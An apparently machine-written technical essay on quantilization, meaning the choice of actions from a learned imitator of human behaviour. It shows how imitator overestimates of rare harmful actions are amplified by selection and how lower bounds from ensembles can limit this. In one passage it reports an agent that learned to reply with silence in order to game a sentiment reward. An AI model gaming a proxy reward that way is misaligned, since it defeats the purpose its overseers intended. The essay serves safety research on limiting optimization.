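# Penalizing uncertain candidates when selecting from a learned imitator of human behaviour

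## Why selecting from an imitator favours its overestimates

Quantilization is a method for choosing actions with a utility function that its designers do not fully trust. An ordinary optimizer takes the action with the highest score, so a single scoring mistake can determine its choice. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, usually the probability that a human would take it. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. At q = 1 this is plain imitation. As q shrinks towards zero, the quantilizer becomes an optimizer over the actions that humans might have taken.

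Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the idea in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a 2016 paper from the AAAI workshop on *AI, Ethics, and Society*. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system tasked with making money in the stock market. The system might crash the market in the process, because its utility function doesn't account for crashes. Human traders seldom crash the market, so an action that does so has very little probability in a human base distribution, and a quantilizer will seldom pick it, however well it scores.

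That protection depends on the base distribution being right, but nobody knows exactly how likely people are to take each action in each situation. Developers can instead train a model on records of human behaviour. The model will overestimate how likely people are to take some actions, and where those actions also score well, selection makes the error larger.

### The guarantee with true human probabilities

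Let H be the human distribution: H(a) is the true probability with which the demonstrators, the people whose behaviour serves as the standard, would take action a in the situation at hand. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks a. An action wholly inside the top fraction gets H(a)/q, since dividing by q makes the surviving probabilities add up to one. The action at the cutoff gets whatever share is left, which cannot exceed H(a)/q, and everything that scores lower gets zero. So for every action

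Q(a) ≤ H(a) / q.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, calls this the quantilizer property. Now take any cost function c that is never negative, multiply both sides by c(a), and add over all actions:

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under H.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the humans, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. MIRI gives both figures. The designers don't have to specify c, so the bound covers harms they never thought of, provided the humans seldom cause them. No other selector can get more utility under the same constraint. If a selector gave some action a probability greater than H(a)/q, it would break the bound for a cost function that penalizes only that action. The best it can do is give the highest-scoring actions their full H(a)/q and the rest zero, which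 is what a quantilizer does.

Even with a perfect base distribution, the bound has limits. It limits expected harm only relative to that of ordinary human behaviour, so it guarantees little where that behaviour is already harmful. Taylor also found that quantilizers do poorly where ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad, because selection may keep most of the expected harm and lose the expected benefit that offset it. The bound also covers only one choice at a time. A single selection at q = 0.02 can make an action 50 times as likely, but two independent selections can make a particular pair of actions 2,500 times as likely, which matters if the harm comes from the combination.

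### What changes with an imitator

One can quantilize without modelling all human behaviour. Carey did so by training a network to imitate only the best-scoring fraction, q, of recorded human runs, on three simulated tasks where the score was only a proxy for good performance. In one task, a hopping robot scored by leaning forward, but good performance meant covering ground and staying upright. There, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than a network that imitated all the runs. On the other two tasks, a car in a valley and video pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitating all the runs, but still beat reinforcement learners trained directly on the score.

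Selecting first and imitating afterwards limits the selection to things people did, but it leaves little data to imitate. Selecting one per cent of the 3,835 runs for the hopping robot leaves about 38, and in a new situation there may be no recorded human actions to select from.

The alternative is to imitate first and select afterwards. Developers train an imitator P on all the demonstrations and then quantilize over it. P gives each action a probability, and developers can draw samples from it. LessWrong's reference entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That is fair for the exact version, but developers can easily build a rough version by drawing N candidates from P, with N around 1/q, scoring them, and returning the best. This method, called best-of-N sampling, makes no action more than N times as likely as it was under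 P.

With P as the base, the argument above gives Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q. To compare the result with the humans, write the same thing in terms of H:

Q(a) ≤ [P(a) / (qH(a))] × H(a).

The old factor 1/q has become P(a)/(qH(a)). The new part, P(a)/H(a), is the overestimation ratio, the factor by which the imitator overstates the probability of a. The original guarantee holds for that action when the ratio is 1, and is 10,000 times weaker when the ratio is 10,000. When H(a) = 0 and P(a) is above zero, no finite factor exists. Carey restates a theorem by Taylor for this last case: if a selector gives any probability to an action that the demonstrators never take, its expected loss has no limit under some hidden cost that the demonstrators themselves hardly incur.

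The quantilizer's expected harm is still at most 1/q times that of plain sampling from the imitator, P. This bound is less reassuring the more harm plain sampling does.

### Five actions, one of them harmful

Suppose a system must choose among five actions, A, B, C, D and X. For each of the first four, the measured utility equals the true value. X has the highest measured utility, but its true value is −1,000.

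| Action | Human probability H | Imitator probability P | Overestimation ratio P/H | Measured utility | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.599999 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| X | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 12 | −1,000 |

X ranks first, so with q = 0.02 a quantilizer over H fills 0.000001 of the 0.02 with X and the rest with D. It picks X with probability 0.000001/0.02, or 0.005%, and otherwise picks D. Over P, X fills 0.01 of the 0.02, so the quantilizer picks it half the time.

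The average true value is 9.95 in the first case and −495 in the second. The average measured utility rises from 10 to 11, so someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the imitator was the better base. Best-of-50 sampling from P is not much safer, because X appears at least once in 50 draws about 39% of the time and is selected whenever it appears.

Harder selection widens the gap:

| q | Chance of X over H | Chance of X over P | Average true value over H | Average true value over P |
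|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0.0001% | 1% | 4.74 | −5.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 10% | 8.39 | −92.40 |
| 0.02 | 0.005% | 50% | 9.95 | −495 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 100% | 9.90 | −1,000 |

Selection over H doubles the average value before the rare disaster starts to reduce the gain, whereas every step of selection over P lowers the average.

This happens only if the utility function misses the harm in X and the imitator overestimates X's probability. With a correct utility function, X would rank last and the quantilizer would never select it at these smaller values of q. With correct probabilities, X would cause an average harm of 0.05. An equally large overestimate for an action with a score of 3 would do no damage at q = 0.02, because the quantilizer would discard that action. Quantilizers are meant to cope with a bad utility function, but they need accurate probabilities to do so.

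### Why ordinary training leaves the error in place

P is an excellent imitator by the usual measures. Its probabilities for X and A are each off by one percentage point. Developers normally train an imitator to minimize log loss, the average of −log P(a) over the actions that the demonstrators took. P's loss is only about 0.01 nats per demonstration above the minimum (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms), and almost all of that excess comes from the slightly low probability for A. X affects the loss directly only when a demonstrator takes it, which happens about once in a million choices.

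*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) makes this point using KL divergence, the average log-ratio between two distributions, whose value depends on which distribution the average is taken over. Imitation training can keep the humans' divergence from the imitator small, but safety depends on the selecting agent's divergence from the humans, which can still be large. The paper proves this with an example in which the agent matches the imitator exactly, and both have a small probability of taking an action that the humans never take. The humans' divergence from the imitator can then be small, but the agent's divergence from the humans is infinite.

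An imitator can reasonably assign X a probability of 0.01 even if X never appears in 100 demonstrations. If the true rate were 1%, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no instance of X in that many demonstrations, so the imitator has no good reason to rule X out.

Two kinds of uncertainty matter here. Aleatoric uncertainty is real variation in what people do in the same situation. A barista may know from years of service that a regular customer orders tea on about seven days in ten and coffee on the others, but still cannot say what the customer will order tomorrow, and another year of observation would not help much. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the barista has not learned. The barista might also guess a 70% chance of tea for a new customer, who may in fact drink tea every day, and a week of orders would remove most of this uncertainty.

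A quantilizer depends on aleatoric uncertainty, the actual variation in what people do. If people always did the same thing in a given situation, the best 2% of their behaviour would be that same thing, and selection would gain nothing. Epistemic uncertainty adds actions to the pool only because the data did not rule them out. Either kind of uncertainty can produce P(X) = 0.01, so the probability alone cannot be used to tell them apart.

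Cohen and colleagues argue that this is normal for an imitator in unfamiliar situations, because it must give some probability to many actions that the demonstrators would never take, and an optimizer can then amplify that probability. Their experiment is indirect evidence, since it used reinforcement learning with a limit on divergence from the imitator, not a quantilizer. The imitator was Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. An agent built on it played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. Its total divergence from Mixtral was limited to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

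The agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then tended to stay silent too, which the sentiment scorer rated as neutral, and once the silence had begun, continuing it added almost no divergence. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the unoptimized model's transcript over the 10-nat agent's in about 85% of comparisons.

Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding to a student with silence, so they infer that the agent was further from real people than from Mixtral. Their guess is plausible, but they did not measure how often human teachers do this. Ten nats is also far more than in the five-action example, where a quantilizer at q = 0.02 can depart from its base by at most ln 50, about 3.9 nats.

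Underestimates have different consequences. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) analyses best-of-N sampling against a good comparison policy and shows that it falls short by little more than the share of that policy's responses to which the base model gives far too little probability. Tolerating more severe underestimates requires drawing more samples. In that analysis the selector ranks candidates by the true reward, so overestimating the probability of a bad response does no harm, because good responses outrank it. When the reward can be wrong about an action like X, overestimates can do harm too. Underestimating the probability of D forfeits some utility, while overestimating that of X makes the selector more likely to pick X, and one choice of X loses a hundred times what one choice of D gains. A correction that leans towards low probabilities accepts more underestimates of actions like D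 in order to reduce overestimates of actions like X.

### What a correction can use at the moment of selection

A correction at selection time either changes the probability that the selector uses for each candidate or stops the selector from choosing at all, without changing the imitator's training. H is not available to the correction, so it has to rely on whatever other information is available.

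The utility scores and the imitator's own probabilities are always available, but they are not enough in the example. They make X look like a very good idea that one person in a hundred would have, much as they make D look like a good idea that one person in fifty would have. An ensemble, meaning several imitators trained for the same task with different seeds, data samples or designs, provides more information. If the imitators agree about D's probability but differ a hundredfold about X's, the disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty about X in particular. The extra models have to be trained beforehand, though ordinary training methods are enough. A Bayesian correction also gives each model a posterior weight, which is the probability that the model is the right one given the demonstrations so far.

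The selector can also ask people. Asking a human who faces the same situation provides new evidence about H, which reweighting existing models cannot do. Letting a human make the choice removes the need for an estimate in that case. Both take people's time, and a handful of answers is too few to distinguish an action that people take once in a thousand times from one they take once in a million.

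## Where the penalty enters the selection

A quantilizer uses each candidate action's probability under the base distribution and its utility score. A correction for the imitator's errors can lower either one. Lowering the probability limits how often the quantilizer can pick the action, whatever its score, while lowering the score only moves the action down the ranking, where it may still be near the top.

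To correct the probability, developers need a lower bound L, a deliberately low estimate of how likely people are to take each action. L is valid for an action a if L(a) ≤ H(a). L could come from an ensemble, a Bayesian posterior or a set of human answers, and the arithmetic of selection is the same in each case. Assuming that L(a) never exceeds the imitator's P(a) also helps. Developers can lower any higher estimate to P(a), and a valid bound stays valid.

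### Thinning

Developers can draw samples from P, but usually not from L. Thinning gets around this. The selector draws an action a from P, keeps it with probability L(a)/P(a), and otherwise throws it away. One draw therefore produces a kept copy of a with probability

P(a) × L(a)/P(a) = L(a).

P(a) cancels, so it no longer matters how badly the imitator overestimated the action, as long as L(a) is low enough.

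Here are the five actions again, with lower bounds invented for the purpose:

| Action | Human probability H | Imitator probability P | Lower bound L | Chance of keeping a draw, L/P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.599999 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 95% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 93% |
| C | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 88% |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 75% |
| X | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1% |

The lower bounds add up to 0.9251, which is the retained mass, Z. The uncertainty penalty removes the remaining 0.0749 of the probability, so the selector keeps nothing on about 7.5% of draws. The bounds are valid for A, B, C and D but not for X, where L is a hundred times lower than the imitator's estimate and still a hundred times above the true probability.

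Two papers on generative models use the same device for other purposes. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) used it to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted works in its training data. They trained two models on separate halves of the data and used the smaller of the two probabilities for each output, so a work that only one model had seen received very little probability. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) extended the method to groups of models, some of which may be unsafe. Both papers measure risk relative to models presumed safe, whereas a quantilizer's standard is human behaviour, and neither ranks outputs by a utility score. The consequences for a quantilizer therefore need a short derivation of their own.

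### The guarantee with a valid lower bound

Dividing L by Z gives a distribution that adds up to one. A quantilizer over it picks a with probability at most L(a)/(qZ), by the quantilizer property. If L is valid for a, then

Q(a) ≤ H(a) / (qZ).

1/Z replaces the overestimation ratio. It is the same for every action and comes to 1.08 in the example. As before, the same factor, here 1/(qZ), limits expected cost relative to that of the humans. For this limit to hold, L only has to be valid for the actions that carry a cost. But the designers don't know which those are, so in practice they want it to be valid for every action that could score well.

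The factor 1/Z arises because the discarded probability must be redistributed among the actions. A selector that always acts can't avoid this factor, because if Q(a) ≤ c × L(a) for every action, summing over all actions gives 1 ≤ cZ, so c is at least 1/Z. Kalai and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their groups of models.

A quantilizer can absorb this factor by selecting less strictly. If developers raise the cut from q to q/Z, the bound becomes

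Q(a) ≤ [L(a)/Z] / [q/Z] = L(a)/q ≤ H(a)/q,

which is the original guarantee. In practice the selector goes down the ranking and adds up L, without dividing by Z, until the total reaches q.

The penalty makes selection milder as Z falls. At q = 0.02 and Z = 0.5, the selector has to draw from the top 4% of the renormalized distribution. When Z has fallen to 0.02, it has to draw from the whole distribution, so the utility score has no influence. If Z is below q, the caps L(a)/q add up to less than one and no cutoff can satisfy them. The selector then has to abstain with probability at least 1 − Z/q or accept a weaker guarantee. With Z = 0.01 and q = 0.02, it would abstain at least half the time.

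Cohen and colleagues apply the same inequality to a reinforcement learner whose divergence from the base is limited. If the base never gives an action more probability than the humans do, the learner's divergence from the base is at least as large as its divergence from the humans. Any policy within the limit for the base is therefore also within it for the humans. They also treat the missing probability as a chance of declining to act, ideally by asking a human for help.

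### The corrected example

Using the lower bounds in the table, the selector fills the total of 0.02 with 0.0001 from X, 0.015 from D and the remaining 0.0049 from C. It therefore picks X 0.5% of the time, D 75% and C 24.5%. The average true value is 4.46, compared with −495 for the quantilizer over P.

Without the adjusted cut, the selector would take the top 2% of the renormalized distribution, which is slightly stricter. The chance of X would rise to 0.54% and the average value would fall to 4.17.

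The correction lowers the probability of X from 50% under P to 0.5%. This is still 100 times the 0.005% under H, compared with 10,000 times without the correction. In general, Q(a) ≤ L(a)/q, so when L is too high, the guarantee weakens by the factor L(a)/H(a), which is 100 for X.

A hundredfold reduction is not quite enough here. Selection averages 4.46, while people acting without any selection average 4.74, so the developers would have done better to let a human choose. Selection does better than people once L(X) is below about 0.000094. Less strict selection also helps, since q = 0.1 with the same bounds gives an average of 6.85. A developer who suspects that some lower bounds are too high therefore has a reason to choose a larger q than the formula for valid bounds suggests.

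If L(X) were zero, the selector would pick D 75% of the time and C 25%, for an average of 9.5. The quantilizer over H averages 9.95. The shortfall comes from the low estimate for D, which gives a quarter of the choices to C.

### Thinning before or after ranking

So far, thinning has come before the cut. The opposite order looks easier to build because it only adds a check to the output of an existing quantilizer. The quantilizer ranks the actions under P and picks one from the top 2%, and the check keeps that action with probability L(a)/P(a). If the bounds are valid, this order also satisfies Q(a) ≤ H(a)/q, because the chance of selecting a and keeping it is at most P(a)/q times L(a)/P(a), which equals L(a)/q.

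In the example, however, thinning after the pool is fixed makes the selector abstain most of the time. Under P, X and D each fill half of the top 2%. Thinning then keeps 1% of the picks of X and 75% of the picks of D, so the selector picks X 0.5% of the time, picks D 37.5% of the time, and abstains the other 62%. The pool was fixed while X still had its inflated probability, and nothing replaces X once the selector discards it. When thinning comes first, C fills the part of the pool that X would have taken.

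Redrawing until the check accepts something divides both chances by the acceptance rate, 0.38, which raises the chance of X to 1.3%. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in general, the risk factor is proportional to how often the procedure produces an output. A selector that abstains 62% of the time therefore has a low risk partly because it abstains.

| Procedure at q = 0.02 | X | D | C | Abstention | Average true value |
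|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilize over H | 0.005% | 99.995% | 0 | 0 | 9.95 |
| Quantilize over P | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | −495 |
| Thin, then rank | 0.5% | 75% | 24.5% | 0 | 4.46 |
| Rank, then thin once | 0.5% | 37.5% | 0 | 62% | 1.69 if a human then chooses |
| Rank, then thin and redraw | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0 | 0 | −3.29 |

The selector keeps 92.5% of draws across all actions, but only 38% among the top-ranked ones. Ranking by an unreliable score puts overestimated actions near the top, so a check placed after the ranking rejects a much larger share of draws than it would across all actions.

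Best-of-N sampling can follow the safer order without knowing Z. The selector draws N candidates from P, thins them, scores the survivors and returns the best, or abstains if none survive. It can return action a only if at least one copy of a survives, which has probability at most N × L(a). If the bounds are valid, no action becomes more than N times as likely as it is among humans. In the example, best-of-50 sampling picks X 0.5% of the time and averages about 4.0. The algorithm of Kalai and colleagues is similar, but it returns the first survivor and has no utility score. The probability that it finds no survivor in N draws is (1 − Z)^N, which is below 0.1% for three draws when Z = 0.9251.

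### Thresholds

A simpler check would reject every candidate whose ratio P(a)/L(a) is above a threshold t and keep all the others. At t = 2, it rejects X, which has a ratio of 100, and keeps the other four, of which D has the highest ratio at 1.33. D then fills the whole top 2%, and the average true value is 10, much better than the 4.46 from thinning.

The guarantee is nonetheless weaker. A candidate can pass with P(a) up to twice L(a), so the bound becomes Q(a) ≤ 2H(a)/q. The result also depends on which side of the threshold an uncertain estimate falls on. The threshold would remove X completely if L(X) were 0.0049, but at 0.005 X would keep its full imitator probability and the selector would pick it half the time. With thinning, the selector would pick X about 25% of the time in both cases. That is also bad, but a small change in the estimate would change the result only slightly.

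Vyas and colleagues prove the same form of guarantee for both versions, a factor of t divided by the acceptance rate, relative to the safe model. The versions differ in how strict the check can be. Thinning works at t = 1, where it keeps a share Z of the draws. In the example, a threshold of 1 would reject all five actions, because L is below P for each. Their proof that the threshold version has a useful acceptance rate starts at t = 2/Z, about 2.2 here.

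Their image experiment gives indirect evidence about when a threshold is a good choice. They added many copies of two pictures to a standard dataset of small photographs, then compared a model trained on all of it with models trained on halves of it. The ratios fell into two well-separated groups, and the copied pictures made up the group with high ratios. A threshold between the groups rejected 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 samples drawn with that threshold was a copy. An imitator's harmful actions may not be as clearly separated from its unusual good ones. A developer who can't see such a gap has little basis for choosing the threshold t, which thinning doesn't require.

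### Penalizing the score instead

Another option is to leave the probabilities unchanged and rank the actions by U − λσ. Here U is the utility score, σ measures the uncertainty about the action (for instance, how much several imitators disagree about its probability), and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

In the example, whether the penalty works depends on q. A penalty of 3 on X alone lowers its score from 12 to 9, which puts it second to D at 10. At q = 0.02, D fills the top 2% and the average true value is 10. At q = 0.1, the same penalty doesn't help. X still ranks above C at 8, so all of its 0.01 probability falls within the top tenth and the selector picks it 10% of the time, as often as without the penalty.

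The penalty's effect also depends on the size of the error in the score. If the utility function had given X a score of 20, a penalty of 3 would have changed nothing at any q. For any λ and any finite σ, some score is high enough to keep X at the top. The selector then picks X with probability P(X)/q, or always if P(X) is at least q. The penalized quantilizer therefore has a bound relative to P but none relative to H. Thinning keeps X at 0.5% whether its score is 12 or 12,000. Developers use a quantilizer because they don't trust the score, so a safeguard that depends on the size of the score's error is a poor fit.

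Putting human probabilities into the score doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a selector knows the true human probabilities H(a) and picks the action with the highest U(a) + β ln H(a). For any β below about 0.2, it picks X every time. Carey makes the general point about methods that choose one action by a weighted sum of utility and imitation. With a continuum of actions, each action has probability zero among the demonstrators, so the possible hidden loss has no limit.

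A penalty on the score is appropriate when the developers doubt that an action is as good as its score indicates. They can also thin the probabilities, because the bound Q(a) ≤ L(a)/q holds for any ranking.

### From single tokens to whole actions

A language model's action is often a long text, which the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model's probability for the text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each given the text so far. Multiplying valid lower bounds on these token probabilities therefore gives a valid lower bound on the probability of the text.

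Overestimates also multiply across tokens. If an imitator overstates each token of a 100-token text by 10%, it overstates the whole text by a factor of about 14,000. A threshold of 2 would reject this text if applied to the whole, but not if applied token by token. The selector therefore has to both check and rank complete actions. Quantilizing each token separately at q = 0.02 would allow a factor of 50 per token, or about 10^17 after ten tokens.

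Cohen and colleagues found a related effect in their experiment with the silent teacher. They made the conversations longer but kept the limit on total divergence the same, which allowed the agent less divergence per token on average. The agent's share of empty replies stayed about the same with a limit of 10 nats and rose with a limit of 20 nats. The small average per token did not prevent silence, because staying silent added so little divergence once the agent had stopped replying.

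The retained mass, Z, also shrinks with length. If the bounds retain 99% of the probability at each token, Z falls below 0.02 after 390 tokens, and a selector with q = 0.02 can no longer meet the original guarantee without abstaining. Measured losses per token have been larger than 1%. Vyas and colleagues trained two language models of 350 million parameters on separate parts of a collection of web text and took the smaller of the two probabilities for each token. On average, log₂(1/Z) was 0.228 bits per token, which corresponds to retaining about 85% of the probability. If that average held over 100 tokens, log₂(1/Z) would be 22.8 bits, and Z would be about 1 in 7 million.

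A factor of 7 million can be acceptable for copyright, because a model that has never seen a given passage has far less than a one-in-7-million chance of writing it by chance. For a quantilizer, the same factor can make the bound useless. If people take a harmful action once in a million choices, 7 million times that rate is more than 1, so the bound rules nothing out. The evidence is indirect because it comes from two models of web text, which could disagree more or less about human actions. The smaller models in the same experiment, with 125 million parameters, lost more than twice as many bits per token, so better models may agree more. Kalai and colleagues expect little overlap between independently trained models on long texts, and more on short or tightly specified outputs such as yes-or-no decisions. They add that differences need not keep accumulating, because a good model tends to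 continue in the style of the existing text.

Renormalizing after every token would let the selector keep generating text, but it would hide how much probability the bounds had removed. Suppose that after a certain opening sentence the bounds retain only 0.001 of the probability, all of it on one continuation. Renormalizing would raise that continuation's probability to 1, a thousand times its bound. Thinning complete texts would instead discard nearly all drafts that begin with that sentence.

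Renormalizing over complete texts is usually infeasible, because Z is then a sum over every text the model could write. *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) points out this difficulty with the copyright method and notes that rejection sampling avoids it if the threshold is high enough. A selector that thins needs only L(a) and P(a) for the drafts it has drawn, and the share of drafts it keeps estimates Z. But if Z is one in 7 million, the selector would need about 7 million drafts for each one it keeps.

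A series of separate choices raises the same problem as a long text. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) shows that a model can satisfy the copyright guarantee on each prompt and still enable verbatim copying, because the guarantee doesn't cover many prompts together. If harm can build up over several selections by a quantilizer, developers have to treat the whole series as one action or divide the permitted factor among its steps.

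## Lower bounds from an ensemble of imitators

The five-action example used made-up lower bounds. Developers can get real ones by comparing the probabilities that the members of an ensemble assign to each candidate. When the demonstrations don't determine a probability, it depends on arbitrary details of training, such as the random starting weights, and differs between members. The spread within the ensemble is meant to estimate this dependence, which is one part of epistemic uncertainty. The spread does not measure the distance to H, so it is zero even if every member overestimates an action's probability by the same factor.

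### Making the members differ

The simplest method is to train the same network several times on all the demonstrations, with different starting weights and a different data order each time. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) reports that this was enough for good performance. Either source of variation can produce nearly all of the disagreement by itself. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026), shuffling the data added only about 4% to the spread of small language models that already had different starting weights. Models that shared their starting weights and the first 0.5% of training, then saw the remaining data in different orders, kept about 92% of the full spread, according to a formula fitted to the paper's results.

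Developers can also train each member on different data. Each can get a bootstrap sample, a random draw from the demonstrations, with replacement, of the same size as the original set. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct demonstrations. In all eight comparisons in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022), ordinary bootstrap ensembles made larger errors than ensembles trained on all the data, by 3% to 38%. Disjoint subsets leave each member with even less data, a fifth of the demonstrations in an ensemble of five.

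For a quantilizer, the choice of training data for each member matters most for rare actions. If an action occurs once in the demonstrations and all five members train on everything, it is in every member's training data. With bootstrap samples, there is a 90% chance that at least one member's sample omits it, and with disjoint data it is missing from four members' data. Varying the data therefore produces low estimates for actions that occur only once, including harmless ones.

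An action like X probably isn't in the demonstrations at all. If so, no member has seen it, however the developers divide the data, and the members disagree about it only because they generalize differently. Different starting weights and data orders may cause more of this disagreement than different samples. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separated the two sources and found that randomness in training contributed more uncertainty than data sampling, though this result wasn't specific to rare actions.

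Forcing ensemble members to disagree doesn't help much. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a training penalty for agreement, the members disagreed more, but the individual models got worse by nearly as much as the ensemble gained.

### Turning several probabilities into one bound

Suppose K members give an action the probabilities p₁ to p_K. There are four common ways to derive a lower bound L from them:

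- Subtract k standard deviations from the mean, and replace a negative result with zero.
- Do the same with the logarithms and convert back: L = exp(mean of ln p − k × standard deviation of ln p). With k = 0 this is the geometric mean.
- Take the minimum.
- Take a low order statistic, such as the second-lowest value.

The table applies these rules to two candidates. One member rates the first candidate at 0.02, and the other four rate it at 0.0001. Four members rate the second candidate at 0.02, and the other rates it at 0.0001. The standard deviations are population values, calculated with a divisor of five.

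| Rule | One member at 0.02, four at 0.0001 | Four members at 0.02, one at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, no penalty | 0.0041 | 0.0160 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −0.0039, so 0 | 0.0081 |
| Geometric mean | 0.00029 | 0.0069 |
| Log rule with k = 1 | 0.000035 | 0.00083 |
| Minimum | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Second-lowest | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

Subtracting k standard deviations from the mean works rather like a vote. If a share f of the members give an action probability h and the others give it almost nothing, the bound is h × (f − k√(f(1 − f))). At k = 1, this is zero unless more than half the members give the action probability h. If four out of five do, the bound is 0.4h, however low the fifth member's estimate is. That may be thousands of times too high if the fifth member is right. The log rule accounts for how far the fifth estimate is from the others, which suits a problem where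 the error is a ratio.

The minimum is a valid lower bound whenever at least one member does not overestimate the action. The first two rules can be made just as strict. No member of a group of K is more than √(K − 1) population standard deviations from the mean, so with five members, setting k = 2 always gives a bound at or below the minimum.

In a large ensemble, the minimum can be too strict, because one badly trained member can drive it close to zero for good actions. Using the second-lowest value instead removes the effect of one such member, but it also discards a correct low value when only one member gives it, as in the right-hand column.

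The thinning procedure can use any of these bounds, with the ensemble mean in place of P. To sample from the mean, the selector picks a member at random and draws an action from it. Under the minimum rule, the selector would keep the first candidate 2.5% of the time. When the second-lowest value exceeds the mean, developers have to lower it to the mean.

For long texts, it is better to take the minimum of the members' probabilities for the whole text than to multiply the minimums at each token. Suppose two members alternate, token by token, in giving half the probability the other gives. After 100 tokens, both give the whole text the same probability, so the minimum equals that probability. The product of the token minimums is lower by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

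### The arithmetic of many candidates

A lower bound that is usually valid can still fail many times when there are many candidates. Suppose each of five ensemble members overestimates any given action with probability one half, independently of the others. All five then overestimate about 3% of actions (one in 32), so even the minimum is too high for about 310 out of 10,000. The second-lowest value is too high whenever at least four members overestimate, which happens for about 1,900.

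How much harm this does depends on the total probability left on the failures. Suppose there are 10,000 harmful actions that people practically never take, all with top scores. Each member assigns a probability of 0.00001 to a random half of them and almost nothing to the rest, so each member, and therefore the ensemble mean, puts 5% of its total probability on harmful actions. These actions more than fill the top 2%, so a quantilizer over the mean with q = 0.02 always picks one. Taking the minimum of five members reduces their total probability to 0.0031, and the selector picks one of them about 16% of the time. With ten members the figure is 0.5%, since each additional independent member halves it.

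Developers may want every bound to be valid at once. Under the same assumptions, an ensemble needs 18 members to have a less than 5% chance that any bound fails among 10,000 candidates, and 25 members for a million candidates.

With the standard-deviation rules, k has to grow instead. If each bound fails with probability δ, the chance that at least one of m bounds fails is at most mδ, whether or not the failures are related. Keeping that chance at 5% therefore requires δ = 0.05/m. If the errors in the log probabilities follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, this gives:

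| Candidates | Permitted failure rate for each | k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005% | 4.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000005% | 5.3 |

Increasing k also rules out some useful actions. If the members' log probabilities for an action have a standard deviation of 0.3, their probabilities typically differ by about 35%. The action's lower bound is then 61% of the geometric mean of those probabilities at k = 1.6, and 27% at k = 4.4.

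Five members also can't support such a strict confidence level, because they give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Allowing for this with Student's t-distribution raises k from 1.6 to 2.1 for one candidate, and from 4.4 to about 28 for 10,000. It is also unknown whether the errors are normal that far into the tail. In practice, developers tune k, and the confidence level attached to it is nominal.

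The count of candidates includes those from earlier decisions. A best-of-50 selector has examined 10,000 candidates after 200 decisions.

### Errors that the members share

Models with the same design and training data probably don't make independent errors. To see how much this matters, suppose that all members err in the same direction on a share c of actions, with overestimates and underestimates equally likely, and that their errors are independent on the rest. The table gives the expected number of actions, out of 10,000, that every member overestimates.

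| Share of actions with a common error, c | 5 members | 20 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 313 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 781 | 500 |
| 0.2 | 1,250 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,656 | 2,500 |

With c = 0.2, adding members never brings the count below 1,000. A larger k may not help either. If the members all give the same wrong number, the standard deviation is zero and the bound equals that number for every k.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divide the average member's excess over the lowest achievable loss into two parts: the spread, which pooling the members' predictions removes, and the excess that remains after pooling. Disagreement reveals only the spread. In the public language models they studied, making the models ten times larger reduced the spread by roughly 24% to 37% and the remaining excess by roughly 42% to 53%, so disagreement revealed a larger share of the error in larger models. This is encouraging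 on average, but rare tokens contribute little to these averages, and a quantilizer's safety depends on rare actions.

### Two precedents

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, used disagreement to recognize images unlike those in the training data. They were dealing with a fault much like an imitator's overestimate of X. A model trained to assign probabilities to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to its own training images. They trained five models from different starting weights, each on the full data, and scored every image by

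mean of ln p − variance of ln p,

an estimate of the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, or WAIC. Because the variance grows with the square of the disagreement, the score hardly penalizes small differences but is severe on large ones. For the candidate that one member rates at 0.02 and four at 0.0001, the score corresponds to a probability of about 0.000003, far below any member's estimate.

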